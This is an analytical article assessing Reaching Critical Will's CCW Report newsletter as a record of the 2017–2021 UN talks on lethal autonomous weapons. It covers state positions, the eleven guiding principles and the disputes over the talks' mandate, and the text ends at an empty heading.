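# Reaching Critical Will's CCW Report on the UN autonomous weapons talks, 2017 to 2021

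## What was the CCW Report, and how far can it be trusted as a record?

The CCW Report is a newsletter about arms control talks at the United Nations in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), publishes it during meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Volumes 5 to 9, published from 2017 to 2021, cover the first formal UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states agreed on no legal definition in those years. WILPF had a stake in the outcome because it belonged to the coalition campaigning for a ban.

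### The treaty and the talks

The CCW dates from 1980. It consists of a general convention and five protocols, each on a type of weapon or its remains. Protocol III, for instance, restricts incendiary weapons, and another protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. States that have joined the convention, called high contracting parties, can add protocols, so a ban on autonomous weapons could in principle become the sixth.

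CCW member states can act only by consensus. Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, explained in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a single objecting country can block a mandate or a decision in the CCW, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Kane thought the consensus rule was clearly important to member states when they took up autonomous weapons in the CCW. Ray Acheson, the newsletter's editor, came to blame the rule for most of what went wrong in the talks.

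According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2014), the parties agreed in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, and 87 countries sent representatives to a first "informal meeting of experts" on 13–16 May 2014. More informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference (a meeting held about every five years that can set new mandates) established a formal, "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE. The decision, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and required a report by the end of that year. "Open-ended" means that any CCW party may take part, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

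The GGE first met on 13–17 November 2017. According to *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025), 86 countries attended. Teicher advised the ICT4Peace Foundation, which also took part, and described the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as the most visible and outspoken group there, at least in public.

WILPF belonged to that campaign, a coalition that non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would select and fire on targets without "meaningful human control", campaigners' phrase for real human command over whom or what a weapon attacks. Women from many countries had founded WILPF in 1915, during the First World War, and its statement to the 2014 meeting (WILPF 2014) presented its opposition to autonomous weapons as a continuation of their protest against tanks, machine guns and chemical weapons. Acheson, who directed Reaching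 Critical Will, delivered WILPF's call for a ban at the same meeting, as the *May 2014 E-News* (Reaching Critical Will 2014) records. Acheson therefore both edited the coverage and spoke in the debate from the beginning.

### The newsletter

The first issue came out on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the first informal meeting, and Reaching Critical Will (2014) published five issues that week. In a launch notice, *CCW begins work on fully autonomous weapons*, Reaching Critical Will (2014) promised subscribers a daily report with highlights from the expert discussions, accounts of side events, and "analysis and advocacy". The second issue already combined reporting with advocacy. In *A cautiously optimistic first day*, Fihn (2014) reported that over 30 governments had spoken, contrasted Canada's view that existing law was sufficient with Pakistan's call for a new protocol, and included Human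 Rights Watch's rebuttal of Canada. Fihn also noted that China had stayed silent in the general debate, which a collection of speeches would not show.

The newsletter had reached its fifth volume by 2017, and each volume from then on covers a calendar year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017) has six issues, all from the GGE's first session and the days after it. The *CCW Report* (2018) has eleven, which followed the talks closely. One came out on each of the first four days of the April session and on every day of the August session, and a final issue followed each session. The *CCW Report* (2019) has eight, seven on two GGE sessions and one on the annual meeting of parties in November.

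The pandemic disrupted this schedule. For volume 8, Reaching Critical Will's *September E-News* (2020) announced a preview edition before that month's session and an analysis afterwards, but did not mention daily issues. Volume 9 had at least ten issues, spread over five months. It started on 13 July 2021 with *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (Acheson, 2021), about a week of online consultations, and had reached its tenth issue by 14 December, when *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* (Acheson, 2021) covered the opening of the Sixth Review Conference. The newsletter was still appearing in 2025.

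The CCW Report always covered more than autonomous weapons. Its coverage of the 2019 annual meeting included incendiary weapons, explosive weapons in towns and cities, mines, gender and the convention's finances, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2019 Meeting of the CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019).

Acheson wrote most of the editorials, and campaign colleagues wrote others. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, wrote the first editorial of volume 5, published the day the GGE first met. In *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, Wareham (2017) called the idea of a non-binding declaration "weak and unambitious", asked for at least four weeks of meetings in 2018, and suggested that if the CCW could not produce a treaty it might be time to leave "this inconclusive talk shop". The rest of the issue came from the same circle. Paul Hannon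 of Mines Action Canada reported on two open letters in which Australian and Canadian AI researchers asked their prime ministers to support a ban, and the issue also carried notices of two reports by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and of a campaign briefing for delegates. Four years later, Moyes (2021) wrote a guest editorial, *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, under the campaign's name.

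The CCW Report was open about this. The front page of that first 2017 issue carries the subtitle "Civil society perspectives", and a box beside Wareham's text lists Acheson as editor, identifies WILPF as a member of the campaign's steering group, and adds that the views expressed are not necessarily those of WILPF or the campaign. That disclaimer is hard to accept fully because the campaign's coordinator wrote the lead article.

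### One issue: 14 November 2017

The second issue of volume 5 covers the GGE's opening day and appeared the next morning. It is a good example because it includes nearly every kind of content found in the newsletter.

Acheson (2017) opened *Confronting reality* with opinion and reported the day's talks afterwards. Acheson concluded from the afternoon's technical panel that "stupid" autonomous weapons were already possible, and that engineers could soon build autonomous weapons but could not give them the judgement needed to comply with the law. Acheson then divided the states into those that wanted a prohibition now and those that preferred to "wait and see".

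The morning's general debate is sorted by what each state wanted done:

| Proposed response | Who supported it, in Acheson's account |
|---|---|
| A pre-emptive ban | 19 states to date; among the day's speakers, Cuba, Pakistan and Panama argued for a binding prohibition, and Pakistan also wanted a moratorium in the meantime |
| A legally binding instrument, contents open | The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries; Brazil saw "enough critical mass" to begin |
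| A political declaration, without legal force | France and Germany, with preliminary support from the European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland |
| National weapons reviews, in which each state checks the legality of its own new weapons | The European Union, Australia and Cambodia |

The categories overlap, with the European Union appearing in two of them, and Acheson also reported some of the disputes between delegations. Pakistan would accept a declaration only as a step towards a treaty, and Chile rejected one as a substitute for a treaty. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and Pakistan thought weapons reviews necessary but insufficient, largely because states conduct them with little transparency and from their own national standpoint. Chile also answered two standard objections to a ban. One was that the technology has civilian uses, and Chile replied that almost all military technology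 does. The other was that such weapons do not yet exist, and Chile replied that in that case nobody should mind prohibiting them.

Acheson was careful to note that the Non-Aligned Movement "did not specifically call for a ban". The figure of 19 is the total number of countries that had endorsed the campaign's call since 2013, not a count of Monday's speeches. Wareham had given the same total the day before.

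After the proposals, the issue covers the debate again by theme, and here the states divide along less predictable lines. Almost everyone wanted some form of human control over weapons, and all the speakers accepted that existing international law applied, but they disagreed about whether it was enough. Sri Lanka and South Korea pointed out that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, was written to regulate human conduct, so its application to machines was uncertain. Spain held that autonomous weapons would violate norms of international law from which no state may depart, yet it wanted the definition to exclude armed drones and the automated defences of ships and aircraft. From the four-way division above alone, a reader would take Spain for a moderate supporter of the Franco-German plan and miss both of these positions.

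The afternoon panel had six speakers. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, said there would be no ethical robots even in 50 years, and that responsibility would always lie with people or their institutions. Gary Marcus of New York University said the AI of 2017 coped badly with unusual situations and common sense, which he thought made it more worrying. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services explained that engineers can find faults in ordinary software by running a series of tests, but have no such procedure for systems that learn. Harmony Mothibe of the South African firm BotsZA spoke about problems with data and with interpreting language. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was sure that autonomous weapons were feasible but doubted that they could comply with the law. He thought they belonged with weapons of mass destruction because they were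 cheap, indiscriminate and easy to spread. Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind argued that the more harm a technology can do, the more human control it needs, and that no weapon should be used in the unpredictable conditions of war without that control.

A summary of this kind can preserve both sides of an exchange. In the discussion, Russia objected that the deployment of autonomous weapons was still too far off. The panellists answered that autonomous weapons able to obey the law were far from deployment, but that crude ones, which might for example target a single category of person, were ready.

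### What the account leaves out

The opening-day issue has a bias that comes from its timing rather than its politics. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists the speakers by day, and China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel all appear under Wednesday 15 November, after the issue had gone out. They are five of the six countries that Wareham's editorial had named as investing in weapons with less and less human control. The sixth is South Korea. Acheson was right that "the majority of voices" had expressed caution that day, but most of the leading developers had yet to make their general statements. Acheson did say that the debate would resume on Wednesday, but someone who cites the issue by itself for the balance of opinion in the GGE will still get it wrong.

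The CCW Report also mixes comment with reporting, sometimes within a sentence. When France told the panel that it would deploy new weapons only in full compliance with humanitarian law, Acheson recorded this and immediately added that, given how states use and sell conventional weapons, it was "of little comfort". The comment is easy to spot there, but harder to separate from the reporting in the volume's last issue, where Acheson's editorial *These are the droids we're looking for* (2017) is mostly argument. In it, Acheson compared what nuclear-armed states say about autonomous and nuclear weapons, using a mocking paraphrase ("they are for deterrence, silly!") that no delegate spoke. Acheson also wrote there that "the vast majority of states" were ready for "some kind of action", which could mean either a treaty ban or a declaration with no legal force.

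The staff also seem to have worked quickly, since the opening-day issue misspells Kazakhstan and Berkeley. Most of that issue is paraphrase, with a quoted phrase here and there, so it should not be cited as a transcript. The UN's recordings are better evidence of a speaker's exact words. Reaching Critical Will's page of *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) says that the UN is recording the entire meeting and links to past sessions.

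Other researchers have used the newsletter in roughly this way. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, took states' positions from the UN's audio files and, "in some cases", from the CCW Report of 4 October 2021. The programme's document archive has been used more widely than its prose. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) links in its footnotes to official UN papers through the Reaching Critical Will website, and Wareham (2014) drew on national statements posted there for the campaign's report on the first informal meeting. These users are competent, but they are also allies. Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch while coordinating the campaign, and Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had jointly prepared a campaign publication on what a treaty should contain. Their reliance on the newsletter is evidence that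 people who had been in the room found it usable, but it is not an independent audit.

### A test: November 2019

A better check is to compare the newsletter with an official text that its writers had not seen, which is possible for the annual meeting of CCW parties on 13–15 November 2019. The parties had to settle how long the GGE would meet over the next two years, and they negotiated the final report in private. In *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, Acheson (2019) called this unprecedented and reported that the plenary room stood empty while delegates, most of them men, crowded into small rooms without interpreters and campaigners had to stay outside. Writing on 18 November, before the final report was out, Acheson told readers "we cannot guarantee our reporting on final agreements to be correct" and advised them to check it against the published text.

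The UN issued that text, its *Final report* (2019), on 13 December. Acheson had written that the GGE would meet for ten days in 2020, on 22–26 June and 10–14 August, and tentatively for another 10 to 20 days in 2021. The official report, also published in French as *Rapport final* (2019), gives the same dates and numbers of days. It adds two conditions that Acheson had reduced to "tentatively" or left out: the 2020 meeting of parties would set the length of the 2021 sessions, and all the sessions depended on the convention's finances. *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, gives the same numbers of days. Acheson also reported, from a late draft, that the text did not mention mines other than anti-personnel mines, and the final version doesn't either. Even the complaint about secrecy has some support in the UN's own list of documents, which includes a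 summary record for only the "public" second part of the last session.

So the newsletter reported the decision correctly under poor conditions. But this is only one case, and an easy one, because numbers and dates are simple to report accurately from a closed meeting. It is weaker evidence of how well Acheson and colleagues summarised long speeches on the law of war.

The newsletter also has an advantage over the official report, because it records which countries held which views. The official report lists the countries that spoke on each subject but attributes no opinion to any of them. On explosive weapons in populated areas, it records only that "certain delegations" were concerned and that others thought the CCW was the wrong place to discuss them. Acheson named Israel, Russia and the United States among the objectors, and the official list confirms that all three spoke. She also quoted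 Russia and Belarus arguing against further restrictions on mines, in a debate that doesn't appear in the official report. The official report is the authority on what the parties decided, but a reader who wants to know which of them were opposed needs the recordings, the posted statements or the newsletter.

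## What did it report on the way to the eleven guiding principles, 2017 to 2019?

By 16 November 2017, the fourth day of the GGE's first session, states were arguing about whether they could proceed without a definition. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) named China, Japan, Latvia, South Korea, Russia and the United States as countries that did not yet want to consider a concrete outcome. All six maintained, in one way or another, that delegates did not yet know what they were talking about. The title refers to China's suggestion that some people were discussing unicorns while others were discussing zebras and donkeys.

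Acheson answered that states could work out a legal definition once they had started on a treaty. Until then, they could simply define an autonomous weapon as one that operates "without human control over the selection and engagement of targets". Acheson also suspected that the talk of confusion was a way to delay. That may be true of some delegations, but Panama, Sri Lanka and Uganda, which all wanted a treaty, considered a working definition a vital starting point, according to the same issue.

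The argument resumed in April 2018. Acheson's colleague Allison Pytlak reported it country by country in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak 2018). Much of it was about weapons that armies already had. Russia wanted any definition to leave out existing systems, however automated. It also did not want to define autonomous weapons by target selection and attack alone, because that might imply that only humans could perform those functions. France and the United Kingdom said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. The previous November, Brazil had refused to support a definition that exempted existing technology. The United States saw no need for a working definition until states had agreed on the political result they wanted.

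An example in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows the difficulty. A presenter described an anti-tank artillery weapon whose operators choose only the target area. After release, two submunitions that nobody can recall scan a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, and either attack a target or destroy themselves. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. It looks like an autonomous weapon under Acheson's minimal definition. The definition was good enough to start a discussion, as Acheson claimed, but adopting it would have largely decided whether a treaty covered weapons already in service.

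The 2017 session settled none of this. The GGE recommended ten more days of talks on the same mandate, and the annual meeting of CCW parties agreed a week later, in a decision quoted in the UN's 2018 report. The group did adopt some conclusions. *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, a summary by the Geneva-based digital policy observatory Digital Watch, includes two that are recognisable as later guiding principles: humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, and the group's work should not hamper civilian research.

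In the volume's last issue, Acheson argued that nuclear-armed states defend autonomous weapons much as they defend nuclear ones, by saying that other countries don't understand the weapons, that nobody need worry about them, and that they bring humanitarian and military benefits. Acheson meant France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and acknowledged that nuclear-armed Pakistan wanted a ban. The comparison explains the opposition as a whole less well, because Japan, Latvia and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, and Acheson had listed them three days earlier among the countries unwilling to act.

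### Counting the supporters of a ban

The number of states calling for a ban rose from 19 to 22 during the November session. It was still 22 when the April 2018 session opened, according to *Time is running out* (Wareham, 2018). By the end of that week, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had joined, bringing the number to 26.

China's support for a ban, which looked like a major gain for the campaign, was heavily qualified. In their closing statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), campaigners told the meeting that China had confirmed its call for a ban was "limited to use only". Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, wrote that China did not support a ban on development or production. China also defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. Pytlak reported five characteristics that it wanted in any definition: lethality, total autonomy, the impossibility of termination, indiscriminate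 effect and the ability to evolve by itself. If a weapon had to have all five, the ban would cover only machines that nobody could stop and that struck indiscriminately. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and it is hard to see why any army would want such a machine, so China could probably have accepted a ban on these terms without giving up anything.

Later counts in the newsletter omitted the qualification. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018) included China among 26 countries that had "called explicitly for a prohibition". In March 2019, *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW* (Acheson, 2019) counted 28 governments in favour of "a complete ban on the development, possession, and use" of the weapons, which cannot be right if China was still among them. The total reached 29 that August, when Jordan joined.

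Acheson also claimed much wider support for a treaty, with or without a complete ban. In August 2018 the newsletter said "the vast majority of states" supported starting negotiations the following year. Wareham's May list had at least 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law. The April session had drawn 84 countries, and about two dozen of them, mostly European, saw no need for new law at that time. Supporters make up a vast majority only if one counts every member of the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, based on their joint statements. That is defensible, but the campaign wanted more than joint statements, and Wareham's report invited those states to confirm their support in national ones.

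### August 2018: ten principles after midnight

At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would "ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, chiefly selecting and attacking targets. France and Germany still preferred a political declaration. *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) reports that the United States and Russia did not want a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct. Both argued that it was enough to apply and comply with existing law.

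Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, quoted and attacked a working paper in which the United States explained its position. The American delegation considered "meaningful human control" a divisive phrase and preferred to speak of human judgement. Its main concern was that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapons systems". It argued that the control or judgement needed would vary with the weapon and its surroundings, and that engineering, testing and training could ensure that the weapon worked as expected. On this view, a weapon that picks its own target can still be carrying out a human decision. Acheson objected that this view relied on software being infallible, and cited a programmer's warning that nobody fully understands how modern code behaves once it is released. This is a fair objection to the American confidence in testing, but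 it does less to answer the claim that the right amount of control depends on the weapon, which the Red Cross and most treaty supporters could have accepted up to a point.

By Thursday the delegates had begun negotiating, but only over the text of their own report. They finished after 1 a.m. on Saturday. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, reported that the only recommendation they could agree on was to continue in 2019 with the existing mandate. The official report confirms this. It recommends ten more days of meetings, with no instruction to negotiate. Acheson blamed Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States for blocking anything more. The official report names no objectors, so it cannot be used to check this. Australia's inclusion is puzzling because five days earlier Acheson had listed it among the apparent supporters of a political declaration. Australia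 may have liked the idea of a declaration without wanting a mandate to write one, but Acheson did not explain the change.

The official report treats the Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean proposal similarly. It lists the three countries' paper in an annex, but its agreed conclusions describe the proposal without naming the sponsors or using the word "meaningful".

Delegations also negotiated a list of ten "possible guiding principles" that night. Acheson wrote that few seemed to have expected to do so, and that on Friday delegations began to realise governments could later use the text to limit discussion. The United States and Russia argued that international human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted on mentioning human rights and ethics. Australia and the United States wanted the text to discuss the possible benefits of autonomy,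 but Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused.

The minority did better on these two subjects than Acheson suggested by judging that it had failed to dictate the content of the conclusions. The agreed text refers to "relevant ethical perspectives" but not to human rights. The Latin American states kept the word "benefits" out of the principles, but under one of them states should still consider using the technology "in upholding compliance with IHL" (humanitarian law). In the issue of 31 August, Acheson had criticised the same idea in the Chair's draft as a claim about benefits.

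### 2019: the words "human control"

*This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson, 2019) reports that the GGE met for only seven days in 2019 because Russia had blocked the recommended ten, and that a Russian demand for less discussion of human control took up the first 45 minutes of the March session. Digital Watch's independent note on that morning, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), mentions "a strong proposal" to shorten the discussion but does not identify who made it.

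During the March session the objectors gave several reasons for their reluctance. By Acheson's summary, Australia argued in a working paper that people have sufficient control over a weapon if they design, test, certify and deploy it and it operates within their rules of engagement and targeting directives. Russia wanted the "specific forms and methods of human control" to remain up to each state, and Israel agreed. The United States said that machines perform some functions better than people, and that less human involvement at the moment of attack can sometimes be more effective. The United Kingdom expected autonomous weapons to make more accurate decisions and to use less explosive force in cities. *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up* (Acheson 2019) reports that the British delegation also argued that a treaty would have no practical effect, and that the Dutch feared a rushed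 agreement could weaken existing humanitarian protections.

Acheson replied that remote weapons had already shown such promises to be unreliable. Armed drones had given their operators inaccurate information, and people had misread the data and killed civilians. Liz O'Sullivan, a technology worker, added at a campaign event that machines would decide too fast for people to predict or respond. These are serious objections to British and American optimism. The Australian and Russian arguments instead concern where in a weapon's life control belongs and who should decide how to exercise it. A government could sincerely hold either view and still reject a phrase that campaigners understood to mean control over every attack.

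Before the two-day August session began, Wareham (2019) complained in a guest editorial, *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*, that "human control" was being replaced by weaker terms such as "human element" and "human-machine interaction". The session ended at 03:08 on 22 August. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons*, reported that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom had objected to every reference to human control. They accepted "consideration of the human element" instead. The American delegation offered to discuss human control in future meetings, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile accepted this offer.

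According to Acheson, these governments rejected the phrase because they were already developing the weapons. Acheson's evidence was a new British call for proposals on autonomous military systems and remarks by Pentagon officials. This shows that the governments had an interest in avoiding restrictions, but not that their stated reasons were false. France's position puzzled even Acheson, because its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not let machines escape "any form of human control".

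Acheson also accused Russia of trying to remove language agreed at earlier sessions. This is accurate for ethics, which the 2018 conclusions mentioned, but less accurate for human control, a phrase that appears in those conclusions only in descriptions of what some states had proposed. The phrase is more prominent in the annexed summary, but the Chair wrote that on his own responsibility.

Another loss attracted less attention. An earlier draft had warned that bias in data sets could "perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", but the final report mentioned only possible bias in data. Ireland and South Africa asked why, since nobody had objected to that wording, and Acheson reported that the two countries got no proper answer. The subject came up again in 2021.

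Throughout these volumes, the newsletter attributes the lack of progress to "a handful" of countries, but which countries these were depended on the question. At the end of the March 2019 session, for instance, *Preventing a march toward dystopia* (Acheson, 2019) listed the opponents of a treaty without South Korea, which had been on the August 2018 list.

| Date and source | What the countries opposed | Countries named |
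|---|---|---|
| November 2017, Acheson | Any concrete outcome for the time being | China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| April 2018, Wareham | Negotiating new law | France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| August 2018, Acheson | Anything beyond discussion | Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| March 2019, Acheson | A new treaty | Australia, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
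| August 2019, Acheson | The words "human control" | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Only Russia and the United States appear every time.

### What the eleven principles say

The August 2019 session added one principle to the ten, and the annual meeting of parties adopted all eleven in November. States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so they bind nobody. Grouped by subject, with their official letters, they are:

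| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| Existing law | (a) Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law. |
| People and machines | (b) Humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful; its quality and extent should reflect factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human. |
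| Precautions | (f) States developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security, hacking, terrorists and proliferation. (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. |
| Limits of the talks | (j) The CCW's work should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework, which seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. |

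In the editorial of 22 August, Acheson said that principle (c), the new one, lacked the words "human control", but she did not say what it contained. She called the report as a whole disappointing. Wareham was slightly more positive about the original ten principles, which she thought showed that the CCW could agree on something, but she thought further principles would be "completely insufficient" without new law.

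Richard Moyes of Article 36, another member of the campaign, went through the principles line by line in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He thought principle (a) added nothing, since no state had ever argued that humanitarian law did not apply, and noted that it left out human rights law. Principle (h), which he traced mainly to the United States, implied that armies already obeyed the law and would obey it better with new technology. Moyes pointed out that commanders can always comply, if necessary by not attacking. He found some use in (b), and more in (c), because it ties human involvement to legal compliance and accepts that the weapon and its setting both matter. He still regarded it as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

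France and Germany presented the same text as an achievement. They issued it through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping, under a political declaration as "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". Moyes observed that this allowed them to claim they had delivered the declaration they had been promising since 2017, although the principles had not changed. That claim would overstate what they had delivered, because the declaration they had in mind in 2018 was to state that human control over the use of force is necessary, and the eleven principles do not say this. The closest wording is "human command and control" in principle (d), which refers to a military hierarchy. Even the alliance's declaration asked states to work on the principles' "further elaboration and expansion".

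The newsletter's disappointment therefore seems justified if the principles are judged by progress towards a treaty. Most of them restate existing duties or protect other interests. Principle (e), on weapons reviews, also falls short of what the Red Cross had asked for. *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018) reports that the Red Cross's chief legal officer, Knut Dörmann, told the August 2018 session that reviews must work to ensure human control but do not amount to it. But the editorial gave principle (c) too little credit. Russia and the United States had accepted that the interaction between people and weapons should ensure lawful use, so treaty supporters could reasonably ask them afterwards what kind of interaction that required.

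### The mandate for 2020 and 2021

The August session ended with states still disagreeing about whether the GGE's next mandate should be to "develop" aspects of a framework or merely "consider" them. The Chair's draft proposed giving the group thirty days over two years to develop "normative and operational frameworks", which could mean a treaty, a set of political guidelines or something weaker. The American delegation took the phrase to mean a treaty and objected, while campaigners disliked it because it might not mean one. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), they asked whether it meant "a legally-binding instrument or another type of product" and called the proposed mandate unambitious.

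In November the parties settled this by using both words. As Acheson quoted the decision, the GGE was to agree by consensus on recommendations for the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of such a framework. It would draw on the eleven principles, its earlier conclusions and further legal, technological and military work. The parties also cut the number of days planned for 2020 from fifteen in the draft to ten. Governments that wanted a treaty could read "development" as permission to work on one, but the mandate did not require the others to negotiate it.

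## What did it report from the pandemic to the Sixth Review Conference, 2020 to 2021?

The GGE met on only five of the ten days planned for 2020, and Russia stayed away. According to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the pandemic prevented the June session, and states sent written comments on the eleven guiding principles instead. The August meeting did not take place either. When delegates met in Geneva on 21–25 September, each country could have one person in the room, and others took part online.

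By then states were also arguing about whether to meet online. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's yearbook chapter on 2020, Bruun reports that most states, including France and the United States, wanted to continue online or in a mixed format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that some delegations lacked the technology and that time differences would cause problems. Russia went further and wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. In the same E-News that invited readers to subscribe for volume 8's preview edition, Reaching Critical Will warned that the disagreement might still stop the September session. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela all attended. All three also favoured new law, so their objection to online meetings did not mean they opposed a treaty.

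Stop Killer Robots counted 56 participating states in *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020), compared with an average of 90 at the eight earlier meetings, and thought late registration was the most likely reason for the drop. Delegates took no decisions. They did agree that human control should guide any future framework, according to Bruun, although the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to speak of "human–machine teaming". A year earlier both countries, along with France and Russia, had rejected every mention of human control. Russia was not there to object this time, so the agreement was weaker than it seemed.

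Russia then insisted that the September meeting had "no official status". In *Areas of Alignment*, Human Rights Watch says that this dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November. Reaching Critical Will's page on the 2020 sessions cites only the pandemic for the postponement of the GGE's November session. The dispute and the pandemic probably both contributed. Bruun thought that Russia in particular might have exploited the argument about formalities to halt the talks. States did not agree on the 2021 dates and office holders until April of that year, when they did so in writing.

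In the first issue of volume 9, Acheson blamed Russia for the lack of a formal session before August 2021 and wrote that over the past year it had "refused to permit meetings" that were not fully in person. This is slightly overstated, since the September session had gone ahead without Russia. The editorial also did not mention the other objectors.

### Summer 2021: what to prohibit

The new Chair, Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, held informal online consultations from 28 June to 2 July. The GGE then met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year, according to Bruun's SIPRI chapter on 2021, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

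In an editorial on the online consultations, dated 13 July, Acheson argued for banning all autonomous weapons, starting with those that target people. Acheson reasoned that a machine built to kill people must use sensors and data to sort those it should attack from those it should not. Similar technologies already misidentify people, and governments already use them to mark out certain groups as threats. Some delegations said they did not understand how a ban on targeting people would work. Acheson answered with an argument from Article 36: the law already prohibits antipersonnel mines and regulates other mines, although both kinds may work in the same way. The difference is whether the mine is meant for a person or an object. Acheson wrote that states could do the same with autonomous weapons.

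The analogy is a good answer to the practical objection, because it shows that lawyers can classify a weapon by its intended target. It is less helpful as a precedent for the CCW, whose own protocol on mines restricts antipersonnel mines without banning them all. States negotiated the general ban outside the CCW, in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which India, Israel, Russia and the United States have never joined.

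The Red Cross proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military in nature. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported the proposal, Bruun reports, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that it was legally feasible. Humanitarian law lets armies attack enemy soldiers, so a rule against machines doing so would need another basis. The Philippines proposed human dignity as that basis, and said that whether a programmer could make an algorithm obey the law was irrelevant.

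In the same editorial, Acheson attacked a French plan to divide the weapons into two classes. States would prohibit "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, which Acheson understood to mean those operating with no human interaction, or perhaps those built by other machines. All others would count as "partially" autonomous and be generally permissible, with regulation for some systems. Acheson objected that the ban, like China's 2018 definition, would cover only extreme cases. Bruun attributes the plan to France and Germany together, and reports that Pecsteen adopted a version of it in his paper for the GGE and that several delegations doubted whether regulators could draw a line by degree of autonomy. Opinion was moving towards regulating how armies use the weapons.

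States were moving closer to agreement on the general shape of the rules. In the second issue, Moyes wrote that many now accepted a "two-tier structure", which would ban some systems outright and impose duties of control on the rest. He admitted that they still differed on whether these rules should be a treaty or a set of best practices. Bruun also found growing support for the two-tier approach.

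### A list of treaty supporters, and a "radical path"

After the first week of the August session, Acheson (2021), in *Convergence against killer robots*, listed 23 states that had called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, along with the Non-Aligned Movement, the Red Cross and the campaign. Ten were Latin American: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Four were European (Austria, Ireland, Malta and Switzerland) and three were African (Algeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa). The other six were China, Iraq, New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the Philippines.

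At least one name on the list, Switzerland, is doubtful, because Bruun describes it as "not supporting a legally binding instrument" in a note on that December's talks. Switzerland may have changed its position in the meantime, or Acheson may have mistaken its interest in prohibitions and regulations for support for a treaty. The rest of the list is more secure, since most of those countries also appear among Bruun's treaty supporters, individually or as members of the African Union or the Non-Aligned Movement.

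Israel had told the session that a mandate to negotiate such an instrument would be a "radical path". Acheson replied that "radical" can mean going to the root of a problem, and that the world needed to depart from decades of spending on weapons. This reply is mostly wordplay, and it would not persuade a delegation that considered negotiations premature. Acheson also reported a better answer from Palestine, which said that after so many years of discussion with experts, states knew the risks and could not extend the talks indefinitely, so prohibition was a rational next step.

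### Biased data and the charge of "denialism"

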